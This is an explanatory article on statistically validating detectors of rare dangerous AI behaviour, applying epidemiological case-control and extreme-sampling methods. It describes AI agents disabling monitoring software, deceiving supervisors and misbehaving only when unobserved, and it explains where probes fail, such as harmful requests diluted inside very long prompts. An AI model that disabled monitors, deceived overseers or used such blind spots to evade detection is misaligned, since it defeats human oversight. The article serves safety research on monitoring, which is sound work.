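# Validating detectors of rare dangerous AI behaviour when only a few positive cases exist

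## The validation problem and the measures it uses

A detector of dangerous AI behaviour searches records of what an AI system did for harmful actions, such as deceiving its supervisors or sabotaging code that a user asked it to write. Each record is usually a transcript, which contains the full text of what the system read and wrote during one task or conversation, plus any commands it ran. Developers of widely used systems accumulate far more transcripts than people could read, so the detector screens them first and people read the ones it flags. The protection this gives depends on how often the detector catches the behaviour when it occurs. The direct way to measure this is to run the detector on confirmed examples, but a developer may have fewer than twenty for the most dangerous behaviours.

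Detectors come in three main forms. A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest kind, each token $j$ of a prompt with $n$ tokens has an activation vector $x_j$. Training finds a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and the prompt's score is

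$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b$$

The probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Since the model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

A trained classifier is a separate model that has learned from labelled examples to score the text itself. A language-model reader is a general-purpose language model given a transcript, a description of the behaviour, and written instructions to check whether the behaviour is there. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built readers of this kind, which they call scanners, to find flaws in the tests that researchers use to measure AI agents.

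Validating any of these means estimating how it will perform on transcripts it has not seen.

### The measures

One of Mohl and colleagues' scanners was a prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that looked for transcripts in which an agent could access the answer to its task without doing the task. Human graders labelled 298 transcripts for the same flaw, and the scanner's flags compare with their labels as follows.

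| | Flaw present (positive) | Flaw absent (negative) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner flags | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| Scanner does not flag | 17 | 252 | 269 |
| Total | 32 | 266 | 298 |

A positive is a transcript in which the behaviour occurred, as far as the best available labelling can confirm, and a negative is one in which it did not. Four measures follow from the counts:

- **Prevalence** is the share of positives in the population to which the detector applies: 32 of 298, or 10.7%.
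- **Recall** is the share of positives that the detector flags: 15 of 32, or 47%. Medical writers call it sensitivity.
- **False positive rate** is the share of negatives that the detector flags: 14 of 266, or 5.3%. Medical papers usually give the complement, specificity, which is 94.7% here.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged transcripts that are positives: 15 of 29, or 52%. Its medical name is positive predictive value.

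Recall uses only the left column of the table and the false positive rate only the right, so each can be measured on its own. Precision takes a number from each column, which makes it depend on prevalence. (These counts define the measures well enough, but they flatter the scanner a little, because its builders refined the prompt on the same transcripts. On benchmarks and tasks they had held back, Mohl and colleagues estimated its recall at 42%.)

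Plain accuracy, the share of transcripts a detector gets right, is nearly useless for judging detectors of rare behaviour. The scanner was right on 267 of the 298 transcripts, but a scanner that never flagged anything would have been right on 266. *Measurement in Health and Disease* (Bland, 2008) makes the same point with an artificial medical test that always comes back negative. The test is correct for 95% of the people tested but misses every patient with the disease.

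Most detectors produce a score and flag anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at which it was measured. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a guard model (a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe) had an average recall of 33.7% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1%, and 44.1% at 2%.

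The AUC, or area under the curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Bland gives an AUC of 0.975 for a blood enzyme that separates heart attacks from unstable angina, so if one patient with each condition is picked at random, the heart-attack patient has the higher level about 97.5% of the time.

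The AUC is a poor summary for a detector that has to run at a very low false positive rate. For example, one detector might score 90% of positives above every negative and the remaining 10% below every negative, while another scores every positive above 90% of the negatives and below the other 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9, but at a threshold that flags 0.1% of negatives, the first catches 90% of positives and the second catches none.

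### Twelve positives from four incidents

An invented example shows how scarcity affects these measures. A developer runs AI agents that occasionally disable the monitoring software on the machines where they work. It has 12 confirmed positive transcripts, three from each of 4 incidents. It also has a probe with a threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic. The probe flags 10 of the 12 positives, and both misses come from the same incident. The developer must say how far the probe can be trusted.

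The probe's false positive rate is easy to estimate because ordinary traffic is plentiful and almost all of it is negative. Suppose that 24 transcripts in every million, or 0.0024%, are positives (this figure is also invented, and a real developer would not know it). Even if the probe caught all of them, they would hardly change the 0.1%.

Recall is the hard part because estimating it requires positives, and reading transcripts at random finds too few. At a rate of 24 positives per million transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 contains 0.24 positives on average, and about 79% of such samples contain none. To expect 12 positives, the developer would have to read 500,000 transcripts. That would take more than 40,000 hours at five minutes per transcript, and the readers would have to recognise every positive they read.

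Epidemiologists have the same problem with rare diseases. StatPearls' *Case Control Studies* gives the example of a disease that strikes 1 person in 1,000 each year. Following 1,000 people for ten years would yield about 10 cases, and this approach becomes impractical for much rarer diseases. Investigators therefore usually use case-control sampling, in which they separately recruit people who have the disease (cases) and people who do not (controls), then compare the two groups. The investigator chooses the ratio of cases to controls, so it does not reflect how common the disease is.

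Researchers also use this design to evaluate diagnostic tests. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, report that they had to use it to study hearing screening for children starting school because prevalence was very low. Researchers can calculate recall from the cases and the false positive rate from the controls, but they cannot get precision directly. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, explain that prevalence in such a sample is set by how many people of each kind the researcher recruited. If the invented developer compared its 12 positives with 12 negatives, prevalence in the sample would be 50%, and any precision or accuracy it calculated from the resulting table would depend on that figure.

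An investigator who knows what fraction of the controls was sampled can correct this by weighting. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg, 289 of whom had one. They kept all 289 cases, drew 289 of the 1,006 patients without a clot at random, and counted each of these controls 3.48 times to make up for the ones left out. Over 100 such samples, the median precision of a common blood test was 0.30, the same as in the full group.

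That result depends on two conditions. First, the controls must represent the source population, from which the cases arose. A developer can usually meet this condition by sampling its own traffic at random. Second, a good reference test must be applied to the whole population, which is harder. All 1,295 patients had an ultrasound scan, so the 289 cases were all the cases that the scan could find. No developer has applied a reference test of that quality to all its transcripts, and the 12 positives in the example are the ones that somebody happened to notice.

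### Sampling error and representativeness

Ten flags out of twelve is a recall of 83%, and there are two separate reasons to doubt the figure.

One source of uncertainty is sampling error. The 12 positives are a small sample of those that could have turned up, and a different sample could have given a different count. If the probe's true recall were only 60%, it would still flag 10 or more of 12 positives about 8% of the time. If its true recall were 95%, it would flag 10 or fewer about 12% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with both a mediocre probe and an excellent one. These calculations also treat the 12 positives as independent, which they are not. Three transcripts from one incident form a cluster. They share a cause and probably resemble each other, so they carry less information than three unrelated positives would.

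Reducing sampling error requires more positives. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100, enough to put a lower bound of about 78% on the recall of a scanner whose true recall is 85%. They estimated that finding 100 would require screening about 1,000 transcripts by hand at a prevalence of 10%. At the invented developer's prevalence of 24 per million, it would require screening more than 4 million. Mohl and colleagues found it difficult to reach 100 even after selecting transcripts that their scanners had flagged.

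The other reason for doubt is that the positives in hand may not be representative of those the detector will have to catch. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, and can make a wrong answer look precise. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccine uptake in India with the official register. The larger survey, which had a median of 25,000 respondents but no random selection, was off by 37% on average, while a designed survey with a median of 2,700 was off by 14%.

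The probes for Gemini show how large the effect can be for an AI detector. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple averaging probe, the kind in the formula above, on prompts that included short requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 13.69% of new short requests. When they hid attack requests in very long prompts full of computer code, it missed 99.13%. Because the probe averages over the whole prompt, a harmful passage of 300 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 3,000 of the average, and the rest of the prompt outweighs it. A language-model reader based on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 6.06% of the long ones, so the long attacks were not inherently harder to detect. A developer who tested the probe on ten thousand short attacks would know its miss rate on short attacks very precisely, but could not use that estimate for long ones.

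Representativeness is a particular worry when the dangerous behaviour comes from the AI system itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give two reasons why positives might be scarce. Training may have largely removed the behaviour, or the model may misbehave only rarely or when it believes that nobody will catch it. In the second case, the positives that people did catch are almost by definition a skewed selection. Their experiments cannot test the effect of this skew because they only simulated scarcity. They trained probes on as few as one to ten positives from a spam dataset and an honesty benchmark, and had plenty more of the same kind to test on.

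Labels can also be right about what a model did but misclassify the behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but the model is probably executing a trained response without aiming to make her believe anything. Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a system acts because of the false belief it will cause. Smith and colleagues point out that the two behaviours may have little in common inside the model, so a detector that catches every instance of one could miss the other entirely. They argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. If so, the number of positives in many existing tests overstates the evidence, because some or all of them may not be strategic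 deception.

No statistical formula can determine whether a sample is representative. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) treats this as a question to argue case by case, by explaining which population the evaluation represents and why that population is appropriate for the intended use.

For the invented developer, the argument turns on the incident with the two misses. If those misses were bad luck, then 83% is a rough estimate of recall and more positives would sharpen it. But the probe flagged all nine transcripts from the other three incidents and only one of three from this one, which may mean that this incident is of a kind the probe handles badly. Taking those rates at face value, if a share $q$ of future positives are of the troublesome kind, recall will be

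$$1 - \tfrac{2}{3}q$$

At $q = 25\%$ this gives the observed 83%, and at $q = 75\%$ it gives 50%. The sample has $q = 25\%$ only because the developer happened to find four incidents and took three transcripts from each.

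## Extreme case-control sampling: how it works and what it gains

The hypothetical developer has only the 12 positives it found, but it can choose whether to use all of them or only the clearest, and which negatives to compare them with. Epidemiologists face the same choices. One of their designs, extreme case-control sampling, compares people at the two far ends of an outcome, such as patients who died of a cancer and patients who lived with it for many years. This variation on ordinary case-control sampling can raise a study's power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect.

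### What survives sampling on the outcome

The central quantity in a case-control study is the odds ratio. An event with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$. The odds ratio divides the odds of disease among people exposed to a risk factor by the odds among unexposed people. For a detector, a flag plays the part of the exposure, so the odds ratio compares the odds that a flagged transcript is positive with the odds that an unflagged one is. Mohl and colleagues' scanner flagged 15 of 32 positives and 14 of 266 negatives, which gives

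$$\frac{15 \times 252}{14 \times 17} = 15.9$$

Suppose the graders had kept all 32 positives but only one in seven negatives, drawn at random. They would expect 2 flagged negatives and 36 unflagged ones. The odds ratio would still be $(15 \times 36)/(2 \times 17) = 15.9$, but precision in the smaller table would rise from 52% to 88%.

Norman Breslow, in the handbook chapter *Case-Control Studies*, traces this result to a 1951 proof by Jerome Cornfield and gives a formula for when it fails. Let $f_{11}$ be the share of flagged positives that enter the sample, $f_{01}$ the share of unflagged positives, $f_{10}$ the share of flagged negatives, and $f_{00}$ the share of unflagged negatives. Then

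$$\text{OR}_{\text{sample}} = \text{OR}_{\text{population}} \times \frac{f_{11}\, f_{00}}{f_{10}\, f_{01}}$$

The last factor equals 1 if a transcript's chance of selection depends only on whether it is positive or negative. It can differ from 1 if the chance also depends on whether the probe flags the transcript. For example, the invented developer might discard negatives that look odd. If this removes half of the negatives that the probe flags and none of the others, the odds ratio doubles and the measured false positive rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.05%. The factor also exceeds 1 if flagged positives were easier to find than unflagged ones, which is likely if somebody found the positives with a similar detector.

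The same invariance holds in logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe. Logistic regression treats the log of the odds that a transcript is positive as a weighted sum of its features $x$ plus a constant $b$, the intercept:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid x)}{P(\text{negative} \mid x)} = b + w^{\top}x$$

Suppose each positive enters the sample with probability $f_1$ and each negative with probability $f_0$, whatever their features. The odds within the sample are then $f_1/f_0$ times the odds in the population, so

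$$\log \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid x, \text{sampled})}{P(\text{negative} \mid x, \text{sampled})} = b + \log\frac{f_1}{f_0} + w^{\top}x$$

Case-control sampling changes the intercept of a logistic model but not its weights. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit the model to case-control data as if they had followed the population forward in time, and still get correct odds ratios and large-sample standard errors.

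To turn a score back into a probability, the developer has to know $f_1$ and $f_0$. It knows $f_0$ because it drew the negatives itself, but $f_1$ depends on how many positives went unnoticed. Suppose the 12 positives came from a million transcripts, which at the invented rate contain 24, and the developer adds 12,000 random negatives. Then $f_1 = 0.5$, $f_0$ is about 0.012, and the shift is $\log(0.5/0.012) = 3.7$. A transcript that the fitted model scores at 50% has a probability of about 2.3%. If the developer wrongly believed it had found every positive, it would use $f_1 = 1$ and get 1.2%. The shift is the same for every transcript, so it doesn't change their ranking or the AUC, and recall at a given false positive rate needs no correction.

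### How many negatives to draw

Negatives are plentiful, so the obvious move is to draw many for each positive, but the returns usually fall off quickly. Suppose the developer compares the average score of $n$ positives with the average score of $mn$ negatives, and scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups. The variance of the difference is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \cdot \frac{m+1}{m}$$

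Even with unlimited negatives, this would fall only to $\sigma^2/n$. The efficiency of $m$ negatives per positive, relative to an unlimited supply, is therefore $m/(m+1)$, which is 50% with one, 80% with four, and 91% with ten. Breslow gives the same formula for case-control studies and says that it is often inadvisable to go beyond four. He also calculates that a study with $m$ controls per case needs only $(m+1)/(2m)$ as many cases as one with equal numbers to reach the same power. By that formula, 12 positives with four negatives each have about the same power as 19 positives with 19 negatives, and adding more negatives can never give 12 positives more power than 24 positives with 24 negatives.

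The limit of four controls per case has exceptions that apply to detectors. Breslow mentions studies where controls cost much less than cases and studies that aim to estimate a large effect accurately. *A Simulation Study of Relative Efficiency and Bias* (2013) found that going beyond the usual four or five controls improved efficiency and reduced bias, especially with few cases, a strong relation between exposure and outcome, and a skewed exposure. Validating a good detector meets these three conditions, since there are few positives and the detector flags most of them and hardly any negatives.

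The invented probe shows how far off the rule can be. The variance of a log odds ratio is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts in the table. The positives contribute $1/10 + 1/2 = 0.6$. With four negatives per positive there are 48 negatives, and at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 95% of such samples contain no flagged negative at all, which leaves the odds ratio undefined. For the negatives to add only 0.15 to the variance, which corresponds to 80% efficiency, the developer needs about 6,700 of them, or more than 550 per positive. (It needs large numbers of negatives to set its threshold in any case.)

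Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, add that the rule of four assumes the conventional 5% significance level. Researchers who scan millions of genetic variants use far stricter levels to limit false positives. At a level of 5 in 100 million, a study with 20% power at one control per case reaches 65% with four and 84% with fifty. At the 5% level, a study that starts from 20% never exceeds about 35%, however many controls it adds. An AI developer who tests thousands of a model's internal features for a link to some behaviour also needs a stricter level, and so should sample more than four negatives per positive.

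Katki and colleagues also found that extra controls helped more when there were more cases. This looks like the opposite of the 2013 result, but the two studies measured the benefit differently. Katki and colleagues measured the factor by which extra controls shrink the p-value, and that factor grows as the p-value gets smaller. The 2013 study measured the efficiency and bias of the estimates, which is closer to what someone validating a detector wants to know.

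Drawing more negatives has two limits. Katki and colleagues warn that more controls do not help when very few cases carry the exposure, and that small biases from unsuitable controls can cancel the gain. The first limit is stricter for a detector because recall depends only on positives, so the invented probe's recall stays at 10 out of 12 even with ten thousand more negatives.

Sampling the negatives also adds noise. *Impact of control selection strategies on GWAS results*, which looked for genetic variants linked to prostate cancer in UK Biobank data, repeated its analysis with ten random sets of controls. Three of the sets produced an extra signal that a larger study had not found. A developer with stored transcripts can easily repeat the sampling to see how much its results change.

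### Comparing the two ends

Sboner, Demichelis and colleagues (2010), in *Molecular sampling of prostate cancer*, used the extreme design to test whether gene activity in a tumour at diagnosis predicts whether the cancer will kill the patient. They had tissue from 1,256 Swedish men with localized cancer, whose doctors had monitored the disease instead of treating it immediately. The researchers excluded 595 men whose outcomes they considered uninformative because the men had died of something else within ten years, or had less than ten years of follow-up and no sign of progression. They excluded another 380 who did not meet their requirements on tissue quality and treatment. That left 165 men who had died of prostate cancer and 116 who had lived for at least ten years without progression, and the researchers measured the activity of 6,100 genes in each man's tumour.

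The contrast did not produce a useful test. In men held back for validation, a model with 18 genes had an AUC of 0.71, against 0.76 for a model that used the Gleason score, a grade that pathologists give a tumour from its appearance under the microscope. Stricter definitions of the two groups improved classification somewhat, but they left fewer men to classify and filled the groups with very high and very low Gleason scores. (Accuracy measured between extreme groups tends to flatter a test.)

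Sboner and colleagues analysed their groups with standard classifiers, including logistic regression, that do not account for how long each man lived. Statisticians then asked whether the design gains power and whether the analysis should use the survival times. In *Is the matched extreme case-control design more powerful than the nested case-control design?*, Støer, Salim and colleagues (2019) compared the extreme design with the usual alternative, nested case-control sampling. In nested sampling, each time a case occurs, the investigator draws controls from the people who are still event-free at that moment, some of whom may become cases later. In the extreme design, every control must still be event-free at a fixed time no earlier than the last case.

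Both designs estimate a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which events occur among people who have not yet had one, and the hazard ratio is the hazard in exposed people divided by the hazard in unexposed people. Støer and colleagues simulated cohorts of 50,000 people, with 500 runs per setting. They counted anyone with an event before a cut-off time as a case and drew controls from people who were still event-free at one, two or three times the cut-off. They estimated power as the share of runs in which the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio excluded 1.

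The extreme design's power advantage over the nested design grew as the controls came from later times, and it was largest for the weakest effects. The advantage was also larger when the hazard rose over time than when it stayed constant. Støer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the cut-off falling later when the hazard was rising, so that doubling or tripling the cut-off time opened a wider gap between cases and controls.

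They also tried the design on real data, looking for an association between dementia and the gene for apolipoprotein E. Seventy-six people developed dementia within ten years of joining the study, and 153 were alive and free of dementia after fifteen. The hazard ratio had a smaller standard error with one extreme control per case than with two nested controls per case.

A short calculation shows where the extra power comes from. Let $S(t)$ be the share of unexposed people who are still event-free at time $t$, and let the hazard ratio be a constant $\theta$. The share of exposed people who are still event-free is then $S(t)^{\theta}$. If cases have their event before $t_0$ and controls are event-free at $t_1$, the odds ratio between the two groups is

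$$\text{OR} = \frac{1 - S(t_0)^{\theta}}{1 - S(t_0)} \times S(t_1)^{1-\theta}$$

Suppose an exposure has a hazard ratio of 1.5, and 10% of unexposed people have had the event by $t_0$. Comparing the cases up to $t_0$ with controls who are event-free at that time gives an odds ratio of 1.54. If the investigator keeps the same early cases but waits to choose controls until half of the unexposed people have had the event, the odds ratio is 2.07. Waiting until three quarters have had it gives 2.92. The exposure is no more harmful, but the groups differ more, so a study of a given size is more likely to detect the association.

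Plain logistic regression works well for detecting an effect because, by the formula, an exposure that does nothing has $\theta = 1$ and an odds ratio of 1 whatever the sampling times. Testing whether the odds ratio differs from 1 is therefore a sound test of whether the exposure matters. But 2.92 is a poor estimate of 1.5, and a study with different cut-offs would get a different number.

Salim, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of incidence and prognosis from ‘extreme’ case-control designs*, accounted for the sampling in the likelihood (the probability of the observed data for each possible hazard ratio). In simulations, this method gave hazard ratios close to those from the full cohort. When they applied it to lethal prostate cancer cases and the longest-surviving controls, the estimated effect of the Gleason score was close to the estimate from all the data.

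Støer and colleagues found that using the survival times gave almost no gain in power over logistic regression, although they had expected it might also make the analysis more efficient. This confirmed what Salim and colleagues had seen. It makes sense because, once $S(t_0)$ and $S(t_1)$ are fixed, the formula matches each odds ratio to one hazard ratio, so the correction mostly converts the result to another scale. The correction adds no people, and the exact event times of the early cases seem to add little information.

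The hazard ratio is still useful for comparing studies because it does not depend on the length of follow-up. However, Støer and colleagues' version of the correction requires the event to be rare and the effect to be constant over time. It also assumes that people drop out of the study for reasons unrelated to the variables in the model.

Edelmann, Ohneberg and colleagues (2020), in *Which patients to sample in clinical cohort studies*, found that sampling extreme groups was good for detecting an effect but poor for estimating its size. One of their cohorts had 686 breast cancer patients, 299 of whom relapsed or died. In the full cohort, patients whose tumours had high levels of the progesterone receptor had a hazard ratio of 0.53. The researchers drew 10,000 samples of about 213 patients with each of several designs. With extreme groups and logistic regression, the receptor was significant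 in every sample, while every other design detected it less than 80% of the time. But the extreme groups gave average hazard ratios of 0.35 and 0.43, depending on how late the controls were sampled, even with a likelihood correction of the kind that Salim and colleagues had proposed. The other designs came close to 0.53. The bias may be partly because relapse was common in this cohort. The researchers recommend extreme groups for screening candidate markers and other designs for estimating the size of an effect.

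### Extremes in genetics

Geneticists use the same idea, called extreme phenotype sampling, for observable traits (phenotypes) that vary continuously, such as weight or blood pressure. When they know everyone's trait value but can afford to genotype only some people, they pick those with the highest and lowest values.

Bjørnland, Langaas and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing gene-environment interaction effects of FTO, MC4R and lifestyle factors on obesity*, did this with HUNT, a health survey of a Norwegian county. They wanted to know whether habits such as exercise change the effect of genes linked to obesity, a kind of interaction that is hard to detect. They genotyped about 25,700 people, roughly half of the participants, mainly from the top and bottom quarters of the waist-to-hip ratio. To check the design, they added a simulated gene to the survey's real data for women aged 20 to 40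 and compared three ways of choosing whom to genotype. Li, Levran and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme sampling design in genetic association mapping of quantitative trait loci*, ran a similar comparison on fully simulated data. In the Li row below, the gene raises the average trait value by 40% in carriers, and the two extreme groups together make up 40% of the sample.

| Power to detect the effect | Everyone genotyped | Extremes only | Random sample of the same size |
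| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bjørnland and colleagues | 84% | 80% | 56% |
| Li and colleagues | 88% | 80% | 47% |

Tong and Hernandez (2019), in *Population genetic simulation study of power in association testing across genetic architectures*, also found that extreme sampling had the most power for rare variants, followed by equal numbers of ordinary cases and controls, and then a random sample.

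Li and colleagues also tried splitting the whole sample at the median and calling the upper half cases and the lower half controls. This required genotyping everyone but had only 70% power, less than comparing the two ends alone. People just above and just below the median are nearly alike, so putting them in opposite groups weakens the comparison. The analysis with 88% power in the table used each person's actual trait value. Leaving out the middle can help if a label has to be yes or no, but keeping the graded value works better when everyone has been measured.

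### When the cases themselves are scarce

In the genetics figures, extreme sampling is worthwhile for someone who can afford to genotype only half of a population, because its 80% should then be compared with 56%. But a developer with 12 positives can run its detector on all of them. For the positives, the 80% should therefore be compared with 84%, which makes extreme sampling the worse choice.

Støer and colleagues recommend the extreme design for studies that must ration a resource, such as stored blood samples. When a disease is rare, the main constraint is that cases arrive slowly. Using only the earliest cases may then lose too much statistical power, and the study may not have time to wait for more extreme controls, so they suggest that nested case-control sampling may be the best choice. Edelmann and colleagues also wrote about cohorts with too many events to measure them all.

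If the invented developer ranked its 12 positives by how blatant they were and kept the top six, the standard error of any average over the positives would rise by about 41%, because halving the sample multiplies the standard error by √2. The six might also come from only two or three of the four incidents. The sample could lose the incident with both misses, which is the best evidence that the probe has a weakness. The developer should keep all 12, grade each one by severity, and use the grades in the analysis.

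### Carrying the design over to AI

These studies all cover patients, populations and genes, so applying them to AI transcripts is an inference, and some parts transfer better than others. The natural substitute for time of death is severity, or how explicit the behaviour is. At one extreme, the agent writes that it is stopping the monitor so that nobody sees its next command. At the other, it never touches the monitor during a long session. In between, it restarts the monitor, reduces logging, or runs a clean-up script that happens to stop the monitor.

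Extreme sampling would save AI developers little work, because it reduces the number of measurements but requires the outcomes to be known first. Epidemiologists already know everyone's outcome and pay for each measurement of the marker. A developer can run a probe on a million transcripts with little compute, but a careful reader has to judge whether each one is positive. To pick the extremes of severity, someone would first have to grade the severity of the transcripts, which is the most laborious step. Extreme sampling saves substantial work only for methods that take a lot of effort per transcript, such as having a researcher trace by hand which internal features led to an action. Even then, a developer with 12 positives would study all of them and reduce only the number of negatives.

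The correction for sampling is also hard to transfer. Salim and colleagues could model survival because time is measured on the same scale for every patient. Grades of severity have no natural unit, and there is no equivalent of $S(t)$ to convert an odds ratio between blatant and harmless transcripts into an effect in ordinary traffic. The use that Edelmann and colleagues recommend does carry over. A developer could compare clear positives with clear negatives to find which of several thousand internal features are worth turning into a probe. The developer would then need other positives, including ambiguous ones, to estimate the probe's recall.

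The rule for choosing controls transfers most directly to AI. Breslow describes the source population as everyone who would have been recorded as a case if they had developed the disease. Controls should be sampled at random from its disease-free members over the period in which the cases arose, and any exclusion that applies to cases must also apply to controls. For AI, this means that negatives should come from the same models, tasks and period as the positives. Using the same model is especially important for a probe, because activations differ between models. How the positives were discovered also matters. If people noticed the four incidents only because those machines kept a second log, the negatives should also come from machines that kept one.

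Nested sampling, which draws controls from the people who are event-free when a case occurs, suggests a way to apply the rule to long sessions. An agent that takes 500 steps has more chances to disable its monitor than one that takes five, so positives will tend to be long. If the negatives are mostly short, a probe may separate the groups by features that merely correlate with length. For an agent that disabled the monitor at step 300, the developer could draw negatives from sessions with the same version of the model, in the same week, that also reached step 300 with the monitor still running.

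This rule conflicts with the search for extreme negatives in a way it does not in medicine. The men who lived ten years with prostate cancer were at risk of dying from it the whole time, so they were extreme and still belonged to the source population. The most harmless transcripts in a developer's logs may come from conversations about poetry, where the agent had no machine to use and no monitor to disable, so they could never have become positives. A probe might separate them from the 12 positives perfectly just by detecting that someone is running commands on a server.

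Negatives can also be too similar to the positives, a problem epidemiologists call overmatching. In Breslow's worst case, a study tests whether a blood-pressure drug prevents heart attacks but matches cases and controls on blood pressure after treatment. The drug works by lowering blood pressure, so the matching removes the effect the study was meant to find. Matching also makes the controls unrepresentative on the matched characteristics. If the developer drew only negatives in which the agent worked on the monitoring software, it could not use them to estimate the false positive rate in ordinary traffic.

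The developer can avoid this problem by using two groups of negatives. The first would be a random sample of the agents' ordinary sessions, used to measure the false positive rate. The second would be sessions in which the agent worked with the monitoring software for a legitimate reason and left it running. Epidemiologists disagree about whether multiple control groups are worth the effort, and Breslow cites an argument that an extra group helps only if the investigator knows which bias it addresses. The developer does know here, because the second group tests whether the probe responds to the subject of monitoring or to the act of disabling it. If the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary sessions and 40% of the legitimate monitoring sessions, it would be responding mostly to the subject.

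## Why clear-cut cases make a detector look better than it is

Recall and AUC measured only on clear-cut cases are usually higher than the detector will achieve in deployment. Comparing blatant positives with clearly harmless conversations makes a signal easier to find, but it leaves out the transcripts in between, where a detector makes most of its mistakes. For example, a probe could flag 40% of legitimate work on monitoring software and miss subtle positives, and this test would not show either problem.

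Medical researchers call this error spectrum bias, after the spectrum of patients from clearly healthy to severely ill. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's performance really varies between groups. The variation becomes a bias when someone measures recall in one group and quotes it for another. Their example is a pregnancy test evaluated among people at an antenatal clinic. Most of the women there are either definitely pregnant or friends and relatives who probably aren't, so the test would look better than it would in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

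### A worked example with normal scores

Suppose a detector's scores have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of transcript. Clear negatives score 0 on average, ordinary positives 1.5, and blatant positives 3. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of clear negatives exceed. For positives with a mean score of $\mu$,

$$\text{recall} = 1 - \Phi(2.33 - \mu), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

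where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the AUC compares two random scores, and the difference between them has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2.

In the table, the "realistic mix" has 80% ordinary positives and 20% blatant ones. The last row also replaces 5% of the negatives with borderline ones, such as sessions where an agent has a good reason to work on the monitor. These borderline negatives score 1.5 on average, the same as ordinary positives.

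| Positives | Negatives | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blatant only | Clear only | 75% | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| Ordinary only | Clear only | 20% | 1.0% | 0.86 |
| Realistic mix | Clear only | 31% | 1.0% | 0.88 |
| Realistic mix | 5% borderline | 31% | 2.0% | 0.87 |

A developer that tested the detector only on blatant positives would report a recall of 75%, but the detector will catch only 31% of the positives it encounters in use. The AUC falls much less, from 0.98 to 0.88, which many readers would still call a good result.

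Leaving out borderline negatives also makes the false positive rate look too low. The detector flags 20% of them, so including them raises the overall rate from 1% to 2%. In a million transcripts, that means about 20,000 false alarms instead of the 10,000 the developer had planned for. The AUC barely changes because only one negative in twenty is borderline. To bring the false positive rate back to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 2.65, and recall would then be 23%, compared with 75% at the same false positive rate in the test on clear-cut transcripts.

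Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a similar effect for diseases that doctors define by a cut-off on a measurement, such as fasting blood glucose for diabetes. Each simulated person had a true value and a measured value with some error. The test misclassified people mostly when their true value was close to the cut-off, so its accuracy depended on how many people were near it. With 20% of people ill and true values spread around a single peak, the test had a recall of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the values formed two separate peaks, with fewer people near the cut-off, recall was 98% and specificity was 99%. They note that a case-control study can produce the two-peaked pattern by taking its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community.

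Some dangerous AI behaviours have no cut-off of this kind. For example, an agent either stops its monitor or leaves it running, so the label may be close to a yes or no. But the evidence a detector uses usually varies in degree, such as how openly the agent discusses what it is doing. This variation alone makes recall depend on the mix of positives, as in the table.

### How large the bias is in medical studies

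The term goes back to Ransohoff and Feinstein's *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978). They warned that a test may look better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease unless researchers evaluate it on a broad range of people with and without the disease. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein associated with bowel cancer. Thomson, Krupey and colleagues had described the test as highly specific in *The Radioimmunoassay of Circulating Carcinoembryonic Antigen of the Human Digestive System* (1969). Doctors who later tried it more widely got positive results in at least a third of patients with colitis or diverticulitis, which are not cancers, but in only one of 43 healthy people. Comparing cancer patients with healthy people could not have exposed these false positives.

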